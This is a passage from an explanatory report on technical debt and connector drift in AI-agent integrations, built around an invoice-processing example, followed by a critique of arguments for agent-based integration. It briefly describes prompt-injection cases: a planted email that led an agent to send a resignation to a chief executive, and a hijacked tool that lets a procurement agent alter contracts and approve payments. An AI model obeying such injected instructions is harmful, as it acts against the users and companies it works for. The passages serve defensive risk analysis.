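Technical debt is future maintenance work created by building something the quick way. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*. In the passage quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, Cunningham says that a little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. *Managing Technical Debt* points out that not all reasons for taking on debt are bad. For example, a company that must enter a year's invoices before a tax deadline may be right to build the adapter quickly and tidy it up afterwards.

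People often use the term for any problem with old software, but it is narrower than that:

- A bug is a fault that makes software give a wrong result. If the adapter reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the merchant meant 3 April, it has a bug, probably from its first day.
- Upkeep is work that even a well-built adapter needs. If the accounting service renames a field, someone has to change the name in the adapter.
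- Technical debt is the extra cost of the shortcut. If the new name should take ten minutes but takes two days, because nobody knows which adapters use the field or how to test them, the debt accounts for the difference.

An adapter can therefore have a lot of technical debt and no bugs, so its users would have no reason to complain until something changed.

### Hidden dependencies

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) describes a kind of debt that reading the code does not reveal. Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote it at Google, where teams could build a system around a machine-learning model quickly but found it hard to maintain. Tools that trace where a model's data comes from and who uses its output were much rarer than tools that list which parts of a program call which others. Under a principle the paper calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything", altering one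 of a model's inputs can change the effect of the rest, because the model mixes them all together.

Sculley and colleagues wrote about models that a company trains on its own data. The principle also applies to the invoice company, which rents a ready-made model and controls fewer of the parts.

| What the adapter depends on | Who can change it | How the company might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its own staff | By comparing versions, if anyone kept them |
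| Tool descriptions | The connectors' makers | By comparing today's tool list with an old copy |
| Model version | The AI developer | From an announcement, or from different results |
| Generated code | The model, each time it writes the code again | By comparing the old and new code |
| Invoice layout | Each supplier | From the next invoice |
| Accounting interface | The accounting service | From release notes or an error message |

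Changing a prompt to handle one case can affect others. Suppose an employee adds a sentence telling the model that a paper merchant writes the day before the month. The model may then read dates that way on an American supplier's invoices too. In conventional code, a programmer could ensure that the rule applied only to the paper merchant.

Correcting a faulty input can cause damage if a model has already adjusted to the fault. Sculley and colleagues give an example in which someone makes such a correction without telling the model's owners. The invoice company could run into the same problem. If its accounting connector recorded every amount a hundred times too small, an employee might tell the model to multiply by a hundred. When the connector's maker fixed the fault, the merchant's bill for 1,250 euros would be recorded as 125,000.

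The adapter's output can also gain users nobody knows about, which the paper calls undeclared consumers. If a colleague builds a budget spreadsheet that reads the agent's bills, someone who makes a seemingly harmless change to how the agent fills in the description field could break the spreadsheet without knowing it exists.

### A script used once

Agents often write a script for a single job. The invoice company might ask for one that moves three years of old bills into a new accounting service, run it once and delete it. Nobody will have to maintain that script, so by the definition above it creates no debt. Deleting it is good practice because leftover code can cause failures. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system.

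A script can still create debt after the company deletes it. Suppose it applied a 20% tax rate to bills that listed none. If an auditor asks about those bills two years later, the company has to reconstruct a rule that it deleted with the script. The company might also have issued a token with broad permissions for the job and forgotten to revoke it.

Many such jobs also turn out to recur. If an employee asks for the same transfer every month, the agent may write a slightly different script each time, leaving the company with a monthly process that nobody designed. A sensible compromise is to cancel the script's access but keep a copy with the records it produced, as documentation that nobody has to maintain.

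### Three changes to the invoice adapter

The company enters most invoices by direct conversion. Suppose, however, that the paper merchant now sends a thousand invoices a month in a fixed format, and a generated adapter handles them. If the accounting service then renames the field "due_date" to "payment_due", this is schema drift, a change over time in the fields, types or meanings of a service's data format.

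With direct conversion, the rename may cause no trouble. Once the connector's maker has updated the tool, the model receives the new name in the list of tools and fills in the right field. The generated adapter, however, keeps sending the old name. If the service requires a due date, it rejects every bill, and the accounts department finds out the same day. If the date is optional and the service ignores names it doesn't recognise, it accepts the bills without one, and the merchant may be the first to notice, when a payment is late.

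A field that keeps its name but changes its meaning is harder to detect than a renamed one, for example if "total" used to include tax and no longer does. Larsen and Moghaddam's software stores each generated adapter under a fingerprint computed from the source and target schemas. Renaming a field changes the fingerprint, so the software generates new code once someone registers the new schema. If only the meaning changes, the fingerprint can stay the same and the old adapter keeps running. They also cite research on how services evolve, which found that developers of loosely connected services get no immediate feedback when a change breaks something.

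The next change is a switch to a new model, perhaps because the AI developer has withdrawn the old one. The generated adapter is unaffected until someone regenerates it. Direct conversion may stop working altogether, since models do not all accept the same settings, though a developer would notice a rejected setting at once. Larsen and Moghaddam had to write a separate layer of software to handle these differences. Some models rejected the randomness setting altogether, and one accepted it only with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The software also had to wait at least 120 seconds for reasoning models before giving up on a request, compared with 60 for the others.

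A model that runs without errors but reads some invoices differently is a greater risk. Newer models are usually better overall but can still do worse on a particular task. In Larsen and Moghaddam's sensor test, accuracy varied considerably between models. If the new model read the merchant's dates with the month first, the company might learn of it weeks later from a sample check or a supplier's complaint.

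The company may not know about every model it depends on. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 had tools that very probably pass requests to a second AI service. The exact number is uncertain because PromptArmor inferred it from a review of the tools. Of the 386 tools it flagged, 24 extract information from documents, much as the invoice agent does. The vendor of such a tool can replace the model behind it without the customer being able to tell.

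Finally, the accounting connector gains a tool that emails statements to suppliers. Invoices go through as before, and no error appears. If the host enables new tools automatically, the agent can use this one in its next task. If the agent previously had no way to send data out, the new tool completes the lethal trifecta. A token without permission to send email, or a policy checker that allows only listed calls, would still block it.

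| Change | Adapter affected | Who would probably notice first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field renamed | Generated | Accounts staff, from rejected bills | The same day |
| Optional field renamed | Generated | A supplier whose payment is late | About a month later |
| Field changes meaning | Both | An accountant comparing bills with statements | At the end of the month or later |
| New model rejects a setting | Direct conversion | A developer, from an error message | The same day |
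| New model reads dates differently | Direct conversion | An employee checking samples, or a supplier | Weeks later |
| Connector gains a tool | Direct conversion | An administrator who rereads the tool list | Possibly only after misuse |

### How connectors change after approval

The new email tool is an example of connector drift, a change in a connector's tools, permissions or instructions after someone approved it. The most detailed count comes from the security vendor PromptArmor, which tracked 2,517 connectors already live in the ChatGPT and Claude directories. Between mid-May and the end of June 2026, 931 of them (37%) changed.

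| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions for the model | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that switched to different addresses | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

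Most of these changes were probably harmless or useful. A new tool may only search, and a rewritten description may only correct a mistake. The 283 connectors with their own instructions partly reflect a new ChatGPT feature that many vendors adopted within weeks. PromptArmor's headline that a connector changes every nine minutes counts all these types of change together, which makes the danger look greater than it is.

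New write powers matter most for security, but they were much rarer. The 21 read-only connectors that gained them are less than 1% of the total, but that figure leaves out connectors that could already write and then gained stronger tools. Dropbox's connector, for example, went from 8 tools to 24, and from 3 that could write to 10. OpenAI labeled 196 of the new ChatGPT tools as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite data. PromptArmor also recorded 64 separate changes to the connector for QuickBooks, an accounting service, which is more than one a day.

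Approval goes out of date because it applies to the connector's name, and the maker can change which tools the connector offers under that name. An administrator reviews the tools and descriptions at the time of approval, but the host later fetches whatever list the connector currently offers. Someone who approved the Dropbox connector in May had reviewed 8 tools, and by the end of June the same approval covered 24. OAuth limits this somewhat, because a connector normally has to ask the user before its token gains a new scope. However, a new tool that works within the existing scopes needs no further consent.

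The public MCP registry makes such changes hard to trace. It keeps old versions of a server's description, software packages and address, but never records its tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, where the names stayed the same but the description or destination changed.

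Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which may mean little. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved to a different host, so a customer's data would go to another computer. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The changes probably did not cause the weaknesses, since careless development could explain both. The scanner's findings were also right only 56% of the time in a manual check.

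*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of the MCP servers it had confirmed on the open internet were gone about 72 hours later, though many of those may have been experiments that nobody else relied on. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested servers from a hosting platform every week and found a slower decline, from 72.7% working in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

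### Agents' performance after tools change

Liu and colleagues also measured how tool changes affect agents. They traced the history of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been modified or dropped by the latest version. For 123 working servers, they had a language model edit the tools in up to five rounds, imitating the changes real developers make. The edits were meant to preserve what the tools could already do. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks before and after the edits, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10.

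| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

The three models performed almost equally with the original tools, so a company that had compared them only on those could not have predicted which would cope best with changes. New tools and rewritten descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools made little difference. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. When the tool's description was edited to add that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up the codes and searched only one station in each city. Its score fell from full marks to 5, even though the tool still worked and the new description was arguably more helpful.

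The results may overstate the effect of change itself. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original tools and kept only those that agents could solve with them, so almost any alteration was likely to lower the scores. The agents also started each task with no memory of the old version, so they may have done worse because the edited toolsets were larger and more complicated. In a further test with 50 real servers, scores fell by 4% to 12%, but that test compared current versions with older ones, and the tasks may have suited the older ones less well. Newer models, which may adapt better, have since replaced all three in the table.

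### Studies of code quality and admitted debt

The quality of a connector's code affects how quickly its makers can respond to a change. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and analysed the code of the 583 that had at least ten stars (GitHub users' marks of approval). Of these 583, 66% had at least one serious code smell, a pattern that does not stop a program from working but makes it harder to understand and change. The most common was overly complicated logic. The study also found serious bugs in 14.4% of the servers it analysed.

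These figures are not unusual for software. Hasan and colleagues cite studies in which some code smells appeared in nearly all Python machine-learning projects, while the typical MCP server had only a few. The analysis predates most of today's servers. It also shows that the 5.5% rate of tool poisoning, which other papers often quote for all 1,899 servers, comes from a scan of 73 and so represents about four cases. Kraishan's pattern search found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, though it could detect only obvious examples.

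Old servers may be a bigger burden than badly written ones. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of the projects it found as low-value or abandoned. Many clients still used a deprecated connection method. Kraishan found serious security warnings in 44.2% of the servers that declared this method, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. If the invoice company depends on an abandoned connector and the accounting service changes, the company has to take over the code or find another connector.

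Researchers have measured debt more directly by searching for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 projects built around language models with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary software projects. These comments made up 3.95% of all comments in the language-model projects, about the same as the 4.10% in the machine-learning projects.

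The typical language-model project went 492 days before its first comment admitting technical debt, compared with 204 days for machine-learning projects, but debt then built up quickly. Programmers eventually removed about half of all such comments, but only 4.2% of those that marked the first shortcut in a file. Later code may depend on that shortcut, which would make it harder to remove. Selvanayagam and colleagues also identified new types of debt, including dependence on a particular model, which accounted for 11.2% of the comments they classified, or only about 16 comments. Of the comments their software had flagged in the sample, 44% were not about debt.

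This method would probably miss most of the debt in agent adapters. It relies on programmers recognizing shortcuts and writing them down, but an employee who asks an agent for an adapter may not know that it contains any. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports, notes that debt often takes time to surface. Most agent adapters are too new for anyone to have measured how much maintenance they need over several years.

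### Agents that repair integrations

Agents may also reduce technical debt. A company that has an agent convert invoices directly has no conversion code to maintain, and an agent that operates a web page can often handle a new layout. When code does break, an agent can rewrite it in minutes. Marro and Torr warn that every prompt and parsing rule becomes something to maintain, but they expect agents to reduce maintenance overall. They suggest that in the long term, agents could pass on news of changes and update or retire old adapters by themselves.

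The best evidence for this view is a test of the repair tool *DeltaMCP* (Pujara, Zhu and Chen, 2026). Many services publish a machine-readable specification of their API. DeltaMCP compares the old and new specifications, identifies which of an MCP server's tools the changes affect, and has a small language model rewrite only those. Pujara and colleagues trained the model on more than 2,000 examples from one part of Microsoft's Azure cloud service and tested it on another part, across five version changes.

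In a comparison with AutoMCP, which regenerates the whole server each time, DeltaMCP altered far fewer tools, and the quality of its code stayed steady from version to version. The quality of AutoMCP's code fell when it had to rewrite many tools, partly because it lost or garbled their inputs. Full regeneration also deletes anything a programmer has added by hand, such as a safeguard or extra logging. The way an agent makes repairs therefore affects whether technical debt shrinks or grows.

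The test covered specifications from a single company, which employs one of the researchers. Azure's specifications are unusually thorough, while a supplier's invoice layout has no specification. Pujara and colleagues checked that the new code ran, that an agent could use it and that it matched the new specification, but not that each value kept its meaning. If the accounting service replaced "total" with "net_total" and "gross_total", an agent could repair the adapter by choosing "net_total". The error message would disappear, but the company would underpay every supplier by the amount of the tax.

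Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of adaptation by giving GPT-5.4 additional components. Adding a memory raised its score on the changed tools from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering almost half of what it had lost. Prompting it to reflect on its mistakes or plan ahead helped slightly less.

Automatic repair therefore saves programmers time, but someone still has to check that the repair is right. If nobody does, the company may have replaced a visible failure with a silent one. Automatic repair also reintroduces the injection risk if the model works from a real invoice.

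### Changelogs and contract tests

Marro and Torr propose that services publish machine-readable changelogs, so that software can find the adapters a change will break. DeltaMCP partially tests this idea by deriving the list of changes from a comparison of specifications. The raw differences between two Azure versions could exceed 500,000 tokens, so Pujara and colleagues had to split them by operation before a model could use them. A changelog written by the service could also explain a change of meaning, which a comparison of field names would miss.

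Another proposal is for the community to maintain reference implementations, which are tested examples of common tasks such as logging in, handling errors and staying within a service's request limits. An agent could copy these instead of inventing its own version. That would make adapters more alike and easier to repair, although a mistake in a popular example would spread to every adapter built from it. Nobody appears to have tested whether reference implementations reduce maintenance costs for agent adapters.

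A contract test automatically checks that a service still behaves as the adapter requires. The invoice company could keep a dozen old invoices with their correct results and send the invoices through the adapter to a test account every night. The paper merchant's invoice, for example, must produce 1250.00, EUR and 2026-04-03. The test would usually catch a renamed field, a model that reads dates differently or a repair that makes the adapter use the wrong total within a day. It would not catch a new tool, because the old invoices would still go through correctly.

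Contract tests are well established in ordinary software, but there is little evidence on how well they work for agents. Larsen and Moghaddam's system does something similar by running new adapter code on a sample before storing it and checking each result against the target schema, though this misses wrong values that fit the schema. When the model converts the data directly, one successful run proves less than it does for stored code, because the model may give a different answer the next time. The company would have to repeat each test several times, and a rare error could still get through.

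### Pinned tools and fresh consent

Pinning means recording what someone approved and comparing it with what the connector offers now. Kraishan recommends that MCP clients pin each server's host and software packages and warn the user if either changes. The registry should also store versions of tool definitions, publish machine-readable differences between them, and require fresh consent when a server moves to another host. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, refers to a related proposal, ETDI, which would combine OAuth with tool definitions to stop a server from turning malicious after approval. Kraishan measured the problem but did not test these remedies.

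If a connector runs on the company's own computer, pinning lets the company keep the approved version for as long as it likes. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommended keeping frozen copies of unstable data, but warned that the copies go out of date and that someone has to maintain several versions. An old connector may also lack a security fix. If the connector runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it at any time. Pinning then lets the company detect the change and block the connector or the new tool, but not go back to the old version.

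Asking for consent after every change would soon cause approval fatigue, since an administrator would get more than one request a day for the QuickBooks connector alone. It would be better to leave new tools switched off until someone wants them, and to ask immediately only about new write powers, wider scopes or a different host. Rewritten tool descriptions are harder to deal with because there are too many for a person to read closely, yet in Liu and colleagues' test they were among the changes that harmed agents most. The company could run its contract tests whenever a description changes, and ask a person only if a result differs.

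### Records and owners

Marro and Torr suggest that every generated adapter should carry information about its version and how it was made. For the paper merchant's invoices, the record might look like this:

```
Adapter:        paper merchant invoices, version 4
Owner:          head of accounts
Generated:      1 December 2026, prompt version 7
Model:          exact name and version
Source format:  merchant's invoice file, version 2
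Target format:  accounting service API, version 5
Last test:      12 sample invoices, all correct
Output used by: budget spreadsheet, tax report
```

When the accounting service announces version 6 of its API, the company can search these records and find every adapter that needs attention. The last line covers undeclared consumers, but only if colleagues report what they build. Restricting who can read the output is more reliable, as Sculley and colleagues note, because it forces people to ask for access. The host software can fill in most of the other lines automatically, so the record takes little effort to create and saves a search later.

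| Remedy | Main benefit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementations | Fewer homemade solutions to common tasks | Proposed |
| Machine-readable changelogs | Show which adapters a change affects | Related method tested on Azure specifications |
| Version and origin records | Show what an adapter depends on | Proposed |
| Contract tests | Catch changed results within about a day | Established in ordinary software, little tested with agents |
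| Pinned tools and fresh consent | Reveal new powers before the agent uses them | Proposed |
| Named owners | Make someone responsible for responding | Not measured |

All these remedies produce warnings, and a warning is useless if it goes to someone who has left the company. Each adapter therefore needs an owner, who should be someone whose work would suffer if it failed, such as the head of accounts, and who can call on a programmer. Agents make it easy to forget to assign an owner, because an employee with no programming experience can create an adapter without involving the department that normally looks after software. The owner can also decide when an adapter is no longer worth keeping. When the paper merchant stops supplying the company, for example, the owner can delete the adapter, cancel its tokens and remove its connectors.

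## The argument for agent-based integration and its critics

Marro and Torr acknowledge most of these problems, including injected instructions, silent errors and technical debt. They still want machine-learning researchers to embrace agents that can connect any two services. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents make integration cheap.
2. Platforms cannot keep out an agent that does what a person can do.
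3. Easier switching and data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service, bring large benefits.
4. The risks are engineering and governance problems that people can manage.

They conclude that people should embrace the practice and build safeguards now, while the technology is still young.

If agents are cheap and hard to block, companies will use them whether or not anyone approves. That is a good reason to build safeguards, but not a reason to welcome the practice, since spam is also cheap and hard to block. Whether to embrace agents depends on how large the benefits are and how well people can manage the risks.

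### The cost of building and the cost of checking

Marro and Torr expect agents to replace weeks of engineering with a few prompts. They think this will particularly help organisations with few technical staff, such as charities and local governments. Agents make adapters cheaper to build, but some of the cost may move to review and maintenance.

A programmer might charge 6,000 euros to connect the mailbox to the accounting service, while an agent does it for 100. If an employee who costs 30 euros an hour then spends ten hours a month checking the invoices, the checking will cancel out the savings in about 20 months. But many companies would never have hired the programmer. If a clerk would otherwise type in a thousand invoices a month at two minutes each, which would take more than 33 hours, the agent saves money even with the checking.

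Checking also takes skill. Marro and Torr cite Bainbridge's observation, in the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", that people who only monitor a process become less able to step in when it fails. A clerk who types every invoice learns what the paper merchant usually charges, while an employee who sees only the exceptions may not. The charities that gain most from cheap adapters are likely to have the fewest people who can review them. The premise is well supported for the cost of building adapters, but not for the total cost, because there are no long-term figures on maintenance.

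### How platforms keep agents out

Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can, so a platform gains little by refusing to offer an API. Agents' rapid progress on web tasks supports this. But a website's owner may still recognise and block an agent that is capable of using the site.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to stop its new assistant, Muse, from shopping on Amazon. Meta declined. Amazon then blocked Muse, and customers who sent it to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords. The block shows that Amazon could recognise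 at least some of Muse's visits.

Developers can make agents harder to recognise, but platforms can respond with stronger defences. Marro and Torr mention Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. If it mistook the invoice agent for a crawler, the agent might copy the nonsense into the company's books, which would be worse than being blocked. They also mention Akirabot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write spam and posted it on more than 80,000 websites, getting past the puzzles meant to stop bots. Website owners have good reason to block such programs, but their defences can also stop legitimate agents.

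### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon brought the claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had voluntarily shared their login details. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site while Amazon's case against it continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for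 Now* (2026).

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the other company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook's platform.

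This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

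The ruling gives agents only limited protection. It was a preliminary judgment about Amazon's chances of winning, and it covered only the anti-hacking laws. Cooley points out that the court might decide differently about a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Platforms can still sue over violations of their terms of service.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Eslinger reported on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's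 assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant on those devices contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August reasoning might not protect it.

Scraping, the bulk copying of a website's content, raises a separate legal question because the scraper is not acting in a customer's account. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that in December a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against the data company Oxylabs.

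Because of these rulings, it matters to the invoice company where its agent runs. An agent that downloads invoices through an employee's browser resembles Comet's assistant, while one on a vendor's servers may have less legal protection. A supplier's terms of use could prohibit both. Most suppliers want their invoices paid and have little reason to object, but a platform that profits from keeping its users has more reason to. Marro and Torr are probably right about what agents can do, but a company cannot depend on access that a platform may withdraw over a weekend.

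### Lock-in to the agent's provider

Many platforms benefit from network effects, in which each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Their owners have a reason to make leaving difficult, because people who would lose their contacts or records tend to stay. An agent can make leaving easier by copying a user's data to another service, or it can let people use both services at once. Marro and Torr cite studies that link lower switching costs to stronger competition, but note that some economists doubt the link always holds.

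The invoice company would benefit too. If an agent could move three years of bills to a cheaper accounting service in an afternoon, the current service would have less power to raise its prices. But the company might then depend on the agent's provider, which could hold the company's prompts, approval rules and adapters, along with the agent's memory of how each supplier writes dates.

Marro and Torr recognise this danger and warn that an agent provider with enough users gains bargaining power over other services, and that its agents may favour services that have commercial deals with it. If the company asked its agent to recommend a cheaper accounting service, the agent might leave out the best one, and the company could not easily find out.

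Users also have to trust the agent's provider with their data. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action filed in November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. The court has not ruled on these claims.

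Platforms can also offer their own agents. The Daily Upside's *The Amazon-Perplexity Legal Fight Heralds the Start of the Shop Bot Wars* reports that experts warn platforms could ban outside agents and make customers use the platform's own. They could also admit outside agents but adjust prices to counter the agents' search for bargains. Amazon began building an assistant called Alexa for Shopping into its search bar in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Customers whose own agents are blocked can still use Amazon's assistant, but it is made by the company that runs the store.

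Marro and Torr propose that agents log which services they considered and why they chose one, and that open protocols let users change providers. They regard open-source models and agent software as the best protection. These measures would help, and a new agent could probably translate the old one's prompts and rules. However, Gray Swan's results suggest that a company that switches to an open model to escape lock-in may become easier to attack.

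### A risk with no complete fix

Marro and Torr describe the risks as engineering and governance challenges that can be overcome. Prompt injection is the hardest risk to reconcile with this view, because there may never be a complete fix.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use of a language model.

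AI developers say much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams, which defenders can reduce but not eliminate. In one of the company's demonstrations, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The best models have become much harder to attack since then, but a low attack success rate does not guarantee that any given attack will fail.

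Government agencies have drawn a stricter conclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organisations to consider dropping low-value processes instead of automating them.

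In one of its scenarios, which resembles the invoice agent, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Under this advice, the invoice company should not let its agent approve payments. Even creating draft bills might count as sensitive, because the invoices contain prices and bank details.

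The agencies' advice conflicts with the idea of connecting any two services, since many services hold sensitive data. But it does not show that the risks are unmanageable. Companies already accept some risks that have no complete fix, such as fraudulent emails to their clerks. David C also recommends managing the risk, mainly through system-level defences.

David C recalls that many websites relied on SQL databases before their developers had protected them against SQL injection, and it took a decade of breaches to get safer defaults. This happened even though SQL injection has a reliable fix. The history supports Marro and Torr's call to build safeguards now, but it also suggests that companies should have them in place before giving agents access to important systems.

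### Narrow tasks with human approval

Marro and Torr consider four alternatives to their position. One is to give agents only narrow tasks that people have approved, and to require approval again before an agent contacts anything outside. The strongest argument for this is that general-purpose agents add risk for little benefit, since much of the work worth automating is repetitive, and a company can define it in advance and give the agent no other permissions. OpenAI similarly advises its users to give specific instructions and review confirmation requests carefully.

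Marro and Torr reply that such strict limits would remove the flexibility and efficiency that make agents useful. They prefer signed permission documents, sandboxes and continuous monitoring.

This reply is weak for the invoice agent, because the company knows which few actions the agent needs and so gains little from flexibility. Listing those actions in a permission document also narrows the task, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a person should approve the agent's actions. Marro and Torr have a point here, because approving every step would soon cause approval fatigue. Their reply is stronger for a personal assistant, whose owner cannot predict every errand.

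### Shared ontologies and standards

Another alternative is for services to agree on what their data means, using shared ontologies and standards. The best argument for this is that it removes the guesswork behind many silent errors. If the paper merchant's software sent each invoice with a currency code and an unambiguous date, ordinary code could enter it without a model having to read the merchant's text. Agreed formats already exist in some fields, such as ISO 20022 for financial messages.

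Marro and Torr answer that agreeing on standards takes a long time, and that few organisations have the expertise to build ontologies. They suggest using established standards where possible and language models elsewhere.

This sensible compromise largely accepts the critics' view that a good standard is better than a model's guess. But easy translation could slow the adoption of standards. If customers' agents can read the merchant's PDFs, the merchant has less reason to pay for structured invoices, and each customer's agent has to interpret the same document separately. An agent could also help the merchant adopt the standard by writing the converter once. Marro and Torr do not examine which effect is stronger.

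### Mandatory open interfaces

Supporters of regulation argue that lawmakers should require platforms to open their interfaces. A platform that profits from closed data has little reason to open up voluntarily, and it is unclear whether users can legally use an agent to work around its barriers. An official API is also safer than an agent in a browser, because it can offer limited permissions and tokens that the user can revoke.

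Such rules have precedents. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose technical specifications that competitors needed. The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones, and the United Kingdom introduced an Open Banking Standard.

Marro and Torr reply that regulation is slow and that agents can give people portability today. They accept that technical solutions also need a legal framework.

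The reply works well for the many small services, such as a paper merchant's customer portal, that regulators are unlikely to deal with individually. It works less well for the dominant platforms that Marro and Torr most want to open up. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its launch, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has lasted more than a year without a final decision. Agents do not yet provide dependable access to these platforms, but legislation might eventually.

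### Platform control to recover costs

Platforms can also argue that they need to control access in order to fund their services. Agents use a platform's servers without looking at the advertising that helps pay for those servers. Amazon earned about $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside. Perplexity has mocked this concern, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, but the service still needs funding. A platform may also have to deal with complaints and refunds when an agent orders the wrong product.

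Marro and Torr largely accept this argument. They say agents should respect the same fees, usage limits and contracts as human developers, and that platforms may need new business models. They also note that websites have no standard way to state which actions an agent may take and how often, so an owner who objects to some uses may end up banning all agents.

This concession weakens their claim that platforms cannot keep agents out. If agents must respect contracts, a platform can still exclude them by prohibiting them in its contract. Marro and Torr could distinguish a fee that covers the cost of agents' visits from a ban that protects the platform from competition, but someone would have to decide whether the terms are fair. Because the platform has an interest in the answer, that decision would probably fall to a court or regulator. Their reply to this objection therefore depends on the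 regulation they consider too slow.

### Contacts, invoices and patient records

The premises are more convincing for some kinds of data than for others. The table compares a person exporting their own contacts, a firm posting invoices and a hospital moving patient records.

| | Personal contacts | Supplier invoices | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit of an agent | Freedom to leave a service | Less typing | Less work when systems differ |
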